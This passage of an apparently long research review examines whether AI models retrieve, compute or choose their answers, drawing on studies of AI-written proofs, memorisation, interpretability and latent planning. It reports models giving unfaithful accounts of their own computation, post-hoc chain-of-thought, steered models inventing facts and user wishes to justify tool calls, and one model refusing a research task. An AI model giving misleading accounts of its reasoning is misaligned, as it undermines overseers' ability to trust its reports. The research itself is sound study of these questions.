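OpenAI: exp(c (log n)^(5/4))

Here c is a positive constant. The polynomial n^k equals exp(k log n), so exp((log n)^a) eventually outgrows it for any a above 1. If both systems had recalled the same unpublished proof, we would expect the same bound, so the difference is modest evidence that they hadn't.

### New constructions and borrowed techniques

On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient way to do it would also solve a huge range of other difficult problems efficiently. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) published text messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years.

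Proofs in this area often use a redundant code to represent possible solutions, so that a test can detect errors by reading only a few places. Moshkovitz said that the new proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" through a recursive construction, and that this was neither the long code nor the short code, which specialists already used. She still thought a proof based on a third, more natural code might exist. A system that followed the field's expectations would probably have tried one of the familiar codes.

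Her testimony is strong evidence that the model did not retrieve a stored proof, and good evidence that the central construction was new. It is weaker evidence that every ingredient was new, since a recursive construction can be built from known pieces. These were also her first impressions of a paper she found almost unreadable without AI help.

Roman Sauer recognised more of what he read in the same release. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' responses, he describes a favourite technique that replaces a manifold (a space that looks flat at close range) with a related object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert extended that work in a later paper. The technique and both papers appeared in OpenAI's solutions to Problems 207 and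 335, which he considered about as different as two problems could be.

Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative" even though he recognised his own trick in them. He says that mathematicians generally reuse a few tricks, and that he had used this one in unexpected contexts himself. The solutions are therefore a clear case of recombination, and of what Boden calls combinational creativity. The system had to connect a technique that somebody had already written down with two problems for which it had no published solution to copy.

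Recombination is harder to recognise when a proof leaves out its sources. Another OpenAI proof established that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical theory. Five experts reviewed the proof. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory was really Yang–Mills. The committee devised stronger tests, which the submission passed. It also found that the earlier work that the construction relies on "is not properly credited".

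The earlier researchers had not proved the theorem, so the Yang–Mills proof was not retrieved as a finished answer. But someone who read only the proof could easily overestimate how much of it was new. Moshkovitz had the reverse complaint about the Unique Games paper because she found its citations often irrelevant. The references in an AI-written proof are therefore poor evidence of what the system used. To measure how much the Yang–Mills proof depended on earlier papers, researchers would have to train a model without them and test whether it could still find a proof.

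### How well models choose what to try

A finished proof usually leaves out the approaches that failed, so it can't show whether the system picked Sauer's technique because it suited the problem or tried many others first. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this kind of selection directly, using AI research instead of mathematics.

Their eight tasks include training language models and selecting data for them. The researchers wrote the tasks from scratch so that no solutions existed online. The model under test proposes an experiment in words, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the result, and the model decides what to try next. Each run can use up to 40 hours of computation on one high-end AI chip. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and the same budget. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became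 the standard for comparison:

compute multiplier = computation the expert needed to reach a score / computation the model needed to reach it

For example, if the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) on seven tasks and refused an eighth. A better memory for published methods might explain the result, but better programming can't, because everyone used the same coding agent.

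Jaffe and Sherburn had another Claude model search the literature and classify 540 final submissions from 18 models. They also classified the experts' submissions.

| Class | What the submission does | Share of experts' submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Follows an existing recipe, perhaps with adjusted settings | 20% |
| Composed | Joins published components in a new arrangement | 72% |
| Modified | Changes the structure of a published component | 8% |
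| Invented | Adds a component that is absent from the literature | 0% |

None of the models' submissions counted as invented either, nor did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. Most submissions from runs with a multiplier of at least 0.5 were composed. So the experts and the better models mainly recombined published methods, and the best model did so more efficiently. If the lack of invention proved that the model didn't choose its experiments, it would prove the same about the experts.

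What a researcher discards is more informative. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated experiments this way, and usually cancelled them only because of bugs. But when Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping. These conditions are good evidence because researchers can check whether the model stops when they are met and continues when they aren't.

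Models look less capable when the task has no clear score. The research group Epoch AI gave six models the kind of work its own staff do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which covers an earlier round, describes tasks including graphic design and planning research projects. The leading models in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In the November round, no model met the standard for employees on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

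Relying on a first attempt doesn't rule out choice. Klein's fire commanders usually took the first action that came to mind, but they were still choosing if they would have rejected it in a situation it didn't suit. The models kept first attempts that fell short, which suggests they evaluated their options badly or not at all. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) reports a similar weakness in a test with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 preferred the same proposal as experienced researchers in 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for agreement among humans.

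Selecting steps towards a fixed goal also seems easier for models than selecting the goal. Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better political science studies than a leading researcher's published ones, but mostly failed to pick better questions. TasteVal supplied the problems, and OpenAI decided to work on Navier–Stokes after hearing rumours that others had solved two famous problems.

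### Why a search can succeed without choosing

A simple program could, in principle, prove any theorem that has a proof. It would write out every possible text in order of length, pass each one to a proof checker and stop when the checker accepted a proof of the theorem. The proof could be new, and the program wouldn't have retrieved it. But few people would say that the program chose the proof, because it tries the same texts in the same order for every theorem.

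No real system could find proofs by writing out every possible sequence of tokens. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes search used about 10,000 agents, which produced some 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, as The Pioneer reports. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, writing out every two-token sequence takes 2 × 50,000² = 5 × 10⁹ tokens, and every three-token sequence takes 3 × 50,000³, or about 4 × 10¹⁴. The search would have ended before it finished the three-token sequences, so the models must have proposed steps far better than random ones.

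A finished proof does not show what selected its approach. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes systems in which agents propose strategies, divide a problem into smaller claims and abandon dead ends, with some agents supervising others. An agent might abandon an approach because it recognised an obstacle, because a checker kept rejecting its work or because a time limit expired, and the proof would look the same.

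Keshet would have to accept that these systems don't retrieve finished answers, but could still say they select by likelihood and external scores. The proofs don't refute Searle's argument either, because Lean checks symbols by their form and a valid proof doesn't establish that its author understood it. For List, the goal of proving the theorem may well be the best explanation of what the agents do, provided their search would change if the goal did. People who think choosing among learned patterns is still choosing would want evidence that an agent dropped a familiar technique because it didn't suit the problem.

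Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they led it to believe the problem was easier. The model may have been imitating texts in which nobody solves open problems, or it may have responded sensibly, as a person might, to news that the task was probably hopeless. A record of its attempts could show whether it tried several techniques and found faults in them, or gave up before trying any.

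OpenAI has not published such records for the October release. The mathematician Henry Wilton complains in Proofs and Prompts that the company disclosed neither how it selected the problems nor how often it failed. The failure rate matters because if thousands of agents each tried a different known technique and a checker kept whatever worked, the appearance of Sauer's technique in two solutions is weak evidence that the model chose it. It would be much stronger evidence if the first few agents had picked that technique both times.

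Useful records would include:

- every problem the developer tried, including the failures
- the instructions people gave, and any later steering
- the papers the agents consulted
- each approach in the order the agents tried it, with the result of every check
- what an agent wrote before it dropped an approach, and the saved state of the run at that point

With the saved state, researchers could restart the search just before an agent rejected a technique, change the fact it gave as its reason, and see over many runs whether it kept the technique. The transcript alone would be less convincing, because the reason an agent writes down may not be why it rejected the technique.

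## Is an answer looked up or worked out inside the model?

A long proof involves too much computation for researchers to trace every step inside the model, but they have traced how a model adds two small numbers. Addition is a useful test because a model could plausibly memorise all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, or it could learn a method that also works for sums it has never seen.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

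Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a more readable approximation of the model out of features and traced which features activated which others. Because the approximation is imperfect, they tested their main findings by changing activations in the original model.

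Researchers found that the model computes 36 + 59 using two pathways in parallel. One estimates the answer. Features for adding a number near 57 activate a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other pathway works out the last digit exactly. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Only 95 ends in 5 and lies within 5 of 92, so the two results together give the right answer.

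The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised table. A table of last digits needs only 100 entries, while a table of full sums would need 10,000. The estimate also uses a stored entry, for numbers near 36 and 60. The model therefore retrieves several small facts and combines them into an answer that it need not have stored. People who add on paper do something similar when they recall that 6 and 9 make 15.

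The same feature is active in texts that contain no plus sign. In a table of astronomical measurements, one observation began at minute 6 and the earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted that it would end at minute 45. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicted the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the last digit comes from 9 + 9 = 18. Simply recalling the citation would not explain this change.

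Models can also combine lookup and working out when they answer factual questions. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then answered Austin. Replacing the Texas features with features for California changed the answer to Sacramento, so the answer depended on the intermediate step. But the researchers also found a shortcut that skipped this step.

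When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the computation again and found the same two pathways, not the schoolbook method. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add by a different process. If so, the explanation was closer to retrieval than the answer was, which is one reason to be cautious about models' accounts of themselves.

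These examples are selected successes. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small part of what the model did. The addition example shows that a model can use both retrieval and calculation in one answer, but not how often this happens.

### Problems whose remembered answer is wrong

Researchers who can't look inside a model can change a familiar problem so that the remembered answer no longer fits. In an early example, *Inverse Scaling* (2023) asked models for a quote ending in "heavy" and supplied the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models were generally more likely to prefer the familiar ending, "fonder", presumably because they had learned the saying better.

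Reasoning models made similar mistakes at first. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) reports that small changes to school-level problems cut average scores by more than half, and often by more than 60% for the best models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high. Later that year, *PHANTOM RECALL* tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants with different answers. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals but did much worse on the variants. Prompting the models to think in a structured way helped but did not close the gap.

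In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one original riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which needs no trick to explain. The researchers gave each riddle to nine models, ten times each, and also tested 100 people.

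| | Original riddles correct | Altered riddles correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Average of all nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

To find out which riddles the models had memorised, the researchers gave them the first 40% of each original and asked for the rest. The better a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed 43% of the riddles almost word for word, and Gemini still answered most of the altered versions correctly, so a model can memorise a riddle without always repeating its answer. If choosing among learned patterns counts as choosing, Gemini's result is the more interesting of the two, although it doesn't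 show that Gemini considered the old answer and rejected it.

The test probably exaggerates how much models rely on lookup. All nine models ran without extended thinking and were asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation, so they had little room to check a remembered answer. Fascendini and colleagues found that 90.8% of the errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick. A model can mistake a plain question for a trick question, and invent a new trick, without recalling the original answer.

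Written reasoning seems to help, but not reliably. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes a reversed version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle in which a game-show contestant normally does better by switching doors. Several models still recommended switching when staying was right, and models without active written reasoning did worst on modified problems overall. In an example from *ReverseMath* (2026), which rewrites mathematics problems to ask for a different quantity, a model correctly worked out that the answer was −1. It then wrote that a number of feet can't be negative and changed its answer to 20, the answer to the original problem. It justified this with the calculation 100 − |−1|, which equals 99. The original answer seems to have overridden the one the model had worked out.

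### How often wrong answers are remembered ones

A lower score on altered problems doesn't show that a model was looking up answers, because the new version may simply be harder. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, measured lookup more directly. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones, using rules to keep totals and timelines consistent. Among the questions a model got wrong in the invented version, they counted how often it gave the answer from the real article:

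shortcut rate = wrong answers that match the real article / all wrong answers

If models failed mainly because they looked up the real answer, close to 100% of their wrong answers would match the real article. For reasoning questions, the share was between 1.0% and 3.2% across nine models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate, scored 95.7% on the real articles and 92.3% on the invented ones. About 2% of its 325 wrong answers to reasoning questions matched the real article.

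All nine models still did significantly worse at reasoning about invented material than about real material. They also did worse when they only had to find an answer stated in the text, which suggests that unfamiliar names make a document harder to process. Accuracy fell as the researchers replaced up to about half of the real details with invented ones, then partly recovered as they replaced the rest, perhaps because remembered facts no longer conflicted with the text.

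Tests of newer models also give little support to the idea that models generally look up their answers. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tests AI systems on research tasks in simulations of real laboratories. Claude Opus 5.5 could name the published study behind 9 of the tasks. It scored 43.3 on those and 43.2 on 22 tasks whose source it didn't recognise. Claude Fable 5.2 named the source of 16 tasks but recalled the study's conclusion for only one. Recognising where a problem came from is therefore weak evidence that a model retrieved the solution.

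A different test removes clues from published logic puzzles, so that several solutions become valid, and checks whether models favour the original one. The three small open models tested in *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) showed no detectable preference for it. Pairs of models often settled on the same default solution, but it was the published one in only 33% of those cases, compared with 42% expected by chance. However, the models may never have trained on these puzzles, in which case they had no memorised solution to look up.

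### Memorisation in single tokens

An answer can contain both recalled and calculated parts, so a single label for the whole answer may hide the difference. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, scored individual tokens in the written reasoning of OLMo 2 13B, a model with searchable training data. At each point, they took the 20 most probable next tokens and compared two rankings, one by the model's probabilities and one by how often each token followed the same words in the training data:

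local memorisation = ρ(P(xᵢ), f(w, xᵢ))

Here xᵢ is a candidate token, P is its probability, w is the text immediately before it and f is the frequency of the combination. The score ρ is the correlation between the two rankings. The researchers calculated similar scores for associations with the prompt and with earlier parts of the model's answer.

In one example, the model had to count how often the word "pitanga" occurred in a list. The correct number was 6, but the model wrote "appearing 5 times". The local score for "5" was 0.81 and the score for associations with the prompt was 0.03, so the model seems to have followed a common phrase instead of its own count.

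Correct steps had higher memorisation scores than incorrect ones on ordinary problems, but lower scores on versions with unusual numbers or formats. So memorisation may help with familiar problems and cause mistakes with unfamiliar ones. Within an incorrect step, the token with the highest score was wrong 31% of the time, about twice as often as a randomly selected token.

Li and colleagues also report that local memorisation accounted for up to 67% of wrong tokens. For those tokens, the local score was the highest of the three, which can happen even when all three are low. The scores also measure agreement with frequencies in the training data, which is a looser standard than recalling a particular passage. A continuation may also be common because it is usually correct.

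### Removing memorised text from the weights

If a model recites and reasons with separate parts of its weights, removing the parts used for one should leave the other intact. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on OLMo-2 7B in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They estimated curvature, which is how sharply the model's prediction error changes as its weights move in different directions. Directions that the model uses for many texts have high curvature on average. A direction that helps it recite one passage matters little for other texts, so its average curvature is low.

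The researchers removed low-curvature parts of the weights in three layers. Before the edit, the model recited 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages exactly. Afterwards it recited 3.4%. On a separate set of historical quotations, the rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Other abilities survived to different degrees:

| Task | Share of original performance that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
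| Answering questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

One problem asked for the total number of sheep in three cities. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly arrived at 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the sum as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model either had memorised arithmetic facts or needed narrowly used parts of its weights to calculate precisely. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a different model, but its table of digits would fit either explanation.

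The results show that recitation and logical reasoning depend on partly different weights, at least in this model. They don't show a clean division, because factual recall and arithmetic fall in between and the edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Better answers on logic tasks also don't always reflect better reasoning. In one published example, the edited model correctly evaluated a true-or-false expression that the original had gotten wrong, but its steps were wrong too.

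### What would show that an answer was only looked up

Proving that a model has stored a problem doesn't prove that it looked up the answer. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) hid one wrong option in each of 513 multiple-choice exam questions and asked six older models to fill it in. On average, the models reproduced the exact wording 14.2% of the time. A question usually gives little indication of how its wrong options were phrased, so the models had probably stored many of these questions, but they could still have worked out some of the answers.

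Three results together would be strong evidence that the model only looked up the answer. First, the model would keep giving the familiar answer when researchers changed the facts that made it correct. Second, it would give the same answer when they changed its internal representation of those facts. For example, it would still answer Austin after they replaced the Texas features with California ones. Third, a model trained without the problem, its solution or close paraphrases would fail to produce the answer.

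A correct response to an altered problem is weaker evidence that the model worked out the answer. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish exact recall from "comprehension", their term for learned associations that survive rewording. A model trained on 10,000 similar school problems may solve the next one by following a familiar pattern, without searching for a solution.

### Why working out an answer isn't enough for choice

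On most accounts, a system has to compute something to choose, because comparing options or checking one against a situation requires processing information about them. But computation isn't sufficient, since a pocket calculator can work out 36 + 59 and has nothing to choose. The two pathways Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add these numbers aren't alternative options either, since each supplies part of the same answer.

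A model can work out which option to favour and still leave out the reason that matters. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) asked seven models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but six of the models preferred walking in all six wordings of the question. Their preference changed smoothly with the distance, much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, so they weren't just repeating a stored answer.

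The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving every time, but its preference depended on distance in the same way. Across the models, changing the purpose of the trip had smaller and less consistent effects than changing the distance. If GPT-OSS-120B had chosen to drive because the car needed washing, the purpose should have mattered more.

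## Does a model weigh alternatives before it commits?

Given the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have written most of the line before finding a rhyme, or it could have settled on "rabbit" early and written towards it. Either process could produce the same couplet, so Lindsey and colleagues examined the model's activations with the method they had used to study how it does addition.

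### Two rhymes at the line break

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that when a model was writing a rhyming couplet, features for two possible rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit", were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The first line ended in "grab it", which activated features for the rhyming sound, and those activated the features for the two words. The "rabbit" features then activated features for making a comparison, which led to wording such as "like a".

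When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The comparison to a rabbit was gone, so the features had influenced the whole line and not only its last word. Similar interventions at other tokens had no effect.

Lindsey and colleagues also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly selected poems, and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. With "green" injected, the model followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme. This is good evidence that such features can drive the output, but it doesn't show that the model checks candidates against what the poem requires. It isn't strong evidence that the model can't check them either, because the injection may have been too strong for any check to overcome.

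The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Their tools may have missed the features in the rest, or the model may not always plan.

### Two diagnoses

Another example is closer to an everyday decision. The prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a mild headache, nausea, pain in the upper right of her abdomen and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had to name one other symptom a doctor should ask about. It answered "visual disturbances", a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

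The prompt did not contain the word "preeclampsia", but features for the condition were active inside the model, as were features for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely answer changed to asking about decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease.

The model seems to have fallen back on a second option, but it might have reached the gallbladder diagnosis even if it had not represented it beforehand, because the abdominal pain and liver enzymes still pointed there with preeclampsia suppressed. Suppressing both diagnoses would help separate these explanations. If the earlier gallbladder features mattered, the model should then ask about something else.

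### A definition of latent planning

Latent planning means internally representing a later word or concept that causes both its own appearance and the wording that leads up to it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, divide this into two conditions:

1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce the word later.
2. Backward planning: the representation causes the model to write a context that the word fits.

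A model writing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may already represent Austin when it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from naming the city. But this would probably meet only the first condition, because the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was called.

Hanna and Ameisen tested five models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights. One prompt was "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", and the model has to write the article before the noun. The two smallest models always wrote "a". Only the largest model reliably wrote "an" where the noun required it, more than 80% of the time.

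Features for "accountant" were active before the article ("a" or "an") appeared. Setting such features to zero made the models worse at producing "an". Models that had failed to produce "an" did much better when these features were multiplied by five. These changes had almost no effect when the right article was "a", probably because the models write "a" by default.

A stored link between "accountant" and "an" could explain this result without planning. To test for a direct link, Hanna and Ameisen boosted the planning features while freezing all the others. The effect was far weaker, so much of the influence must have passed through other features, such as those for saying "a" or "an". The model could also have stored "an accountant" as a single unit. That is less plausible for another of their tasks, which began "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The model had to represent the answer,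 1, to write "is" instead of "are". Models too small to do this reliably could still subtract, and wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

The same models planned little when they wrote couplets. Near the end of the second line, features for the end of a line of poetry caused the model to pick up the rhyming sound from the first line. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for that sound with features for a different one, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. This is forward planning, but they found no strong backward planning, because the new wording did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach than the old wording had. They did find signs of planning over a few words, such as a feature for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night".

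Even the successful "accountant" example shows a model preparing for one word, with no sign that it rejected another, which suggests that a model can plan without weighing alternatives.

### Rhymes and answers in 23 models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used a simpler method on 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. To change a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain", they averaged the activations for lines ending in each sound and added the difference to the model's activations:

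steering vector = 1.5 × (average for "pain" lines − average for "sick" lines)

The researchers steered each model at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. Steering at the last word changed the rhyme in every model, and it also changed words before the rhyme. Google's Gemma2 9B continued a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

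To check whether the earlier words led up to the rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. For example, the model might see only "And stood for years, enduring every", with no instruction to rhyme with "brick". All 23 models still produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the lines had been written in a way that suited that rhyme.

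For questions with two possible answers, such as "an eye" and "a heart", steering at the question mark changed the noun and shifted the article before it, again in all 23 models.

### Information at the line break that most models don't use

Claude 3.5 Haiku represented its rhymes at the line break. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for this in 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They compared what a probe could read at the line break with what the model used there.

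They trained the probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on another 200. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than one at the first word of the second line. This gap generally grew with model size. In Gemma-3, it rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion weights to 38 at 27 billion. But in ordinary text, a probe looking eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on how common each token was. The models therefore stored an unusual amount of information about the rhyme at the line break.

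Ma and Rui then used patching to test whether the models relied on this information. They ran each model on pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". They copied activations from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the model then rhymed with "fear". They patched the rhyme word and the line break separately, one layer at a time, with 20 outputs for each of five pairs.

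In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break at the most effective layer redirected 63% of outputs to the other rhyme. In every other model, including Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect. Those models kept drawing the rhyme from the last word of the first line. Patching that word usually worked well in all but the smallest of them.

In Gemma-3-27B's early layers, too, patching the rhyme word changed the output, but patching the line break did not. This reversed around layer 30 of 62. Ma and Rui traced the switch to five attention heads, components that copy information from one token to another. Changing only what these heads copied from the rhyme word to the line break redirected 57% of outputs, about 90% of the full effect.

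The 63% figure is imprecise because it comes from five pairs of prompts. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 78%, and the individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. But the contrast between models is much larger than this uncertainty, and steering with a larger set of prompts gave the same pattern. A probe alone would have wrongly suggested that the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models also relied on the line break. Ma and Rui note that even in Gemma-3-27B, patched activations might have more influence than the model's own activations normally do.

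### Where the rhyming studies agree and differ

Different models can use different processes to complete the same couplet. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the "grab it" line to a small model, Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so they concluded that the model had improvised. The same model sometimes planned when solving programming problems. While writing code to sort a list by the second item in each entry, it represented a "1" eight tokens before it needed to write it. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket too early, and the program failed its test.

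| Study | Models | What changed the rhyme | Did earlier words lead up to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features for particular words at the line break | Yes, in selected examples |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Features active just before the last word | No |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, up to 14 billion weights | Features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line | Little evidence |
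| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, up to 32 billion weights | Steering at the rhyme word, and in some models at the line break | Yes, to varying degrees |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, up to 70 billion weights | Patching the rhyme word, or the line break in Gemma-3-27B | Not measured |

The studies all found that information about a rhyme can affect the output many words later, and most found that larger models plan more. Two also had overlapping results at the line break. Maar and colleagues found that steering there worked well only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, and Gemma3 27B is also the model that stood out in Ma and Rui's tests.

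Two studies seem to disagree about backward planning in couplets, but they measured it differently. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and let an unsteered model complete the second, so only the earlier words could suggest the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while they compared the old and new wording. The steering may have been strong enough to hide a modest contribution from the wording.

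The results on "a" and "an" also conflict less than they seem to. Hanna and Ameisen's threshold of 14 billion weights is for getting the article right reliably. Maar and colleagues tested only whether steering made one article more common, which can happen in a model that still makes many mistakes. Hanna and Ameisen did find partly developed planning features in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights.

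Instead of using the line break to plan, a model can look back at the rhyme word each time it writes a new word, and Maar and colleagues' results suggest that many models do. But most of these experiments swap one rhyming sound for another, which is a little like editing the first line of the poem. They show that the sound affects what follows, but they don't show that the model had two particular words available and settled on one. Lindsey and colleagues' couplet is still the best evidence for that.

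### Decisions before written reasoning

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested whether reasoning models decide what to do while they write out their reasoning. They studied a simple decision, whether to call a tool such as a search function or answer without one. They used two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two sets of test questions, When2Call and BFCL.

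A probe applied before the first word of reasoning predicted whether the model would call a tool. Given one case in which the model called a tool and one in which it didn't, the probe ranked them correctly over 90% of the time in all four combinations of model and test, and over 95% in three. Its accuracy fell early in the written reasoning and recovered by the end. The decision it predicted before the reasoning matched the one at the end more than 80% of the time.

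The probe might have been reading how easy the question was. If a user asks for the weather and the only available tool gives the weather, the right decision is obvious from the prompt, and a probe could detect this whether or not the model had decided anything. The researchers therefore also steered the models, using the average difference between activations before tool calls and before other answers. They report flipping 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and test. With the strongest steering and written reasoning switched on, the results were:

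| Model | Test | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so the effect was specific to tool use.

When steering changed a decision, the model often justified the new decision in its written reasoning. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only tool available changed the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it noted the same problem, then reasoned that the correct action was to set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified the changes in reasoning. For tool calls induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call, they agreed on a category in 58 cases. In 53 of these,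 both judged that Qwen3-4B had invented facts, settings or user wishes to support the call. When steering prevented a call, the model more often hesitated at length.

Esakkiraja and colleagues calculated the steering direction from activations before the reasoning but applied it throughout the model's output, so they did not show that changing the early activations alone would flip a decision. Steering the whole output may also explain why Qwen3-4B was easier to steer with written reasoning than without it, since a longer text has more points at which steering can affect the decision.

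### Answers that models settle in advance

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found similar early commitments in five smaller models trained to follow instructions but not specifically to reason. The models answered yes-or-no questions about anachronisms, sports, social behaviour and logic. Before the models wrote any reasoning, probes could predict most answers, except on the logic questions.

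The researchers also replaced the written reasoning with three dots and asked for the answer. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of answers changed. This is better evidence of early commitment than a probe, because the models usually gave the same answers without the reasoning that supposedly led to them.

Steering flipped answers far more often than equally large changes in random directions did, especially in the larger models. After steering, some models invented facts, such as Lionel Messi playing basketball, while others stated the right facts but drew the wrong conclusion. For example, one wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that they were.

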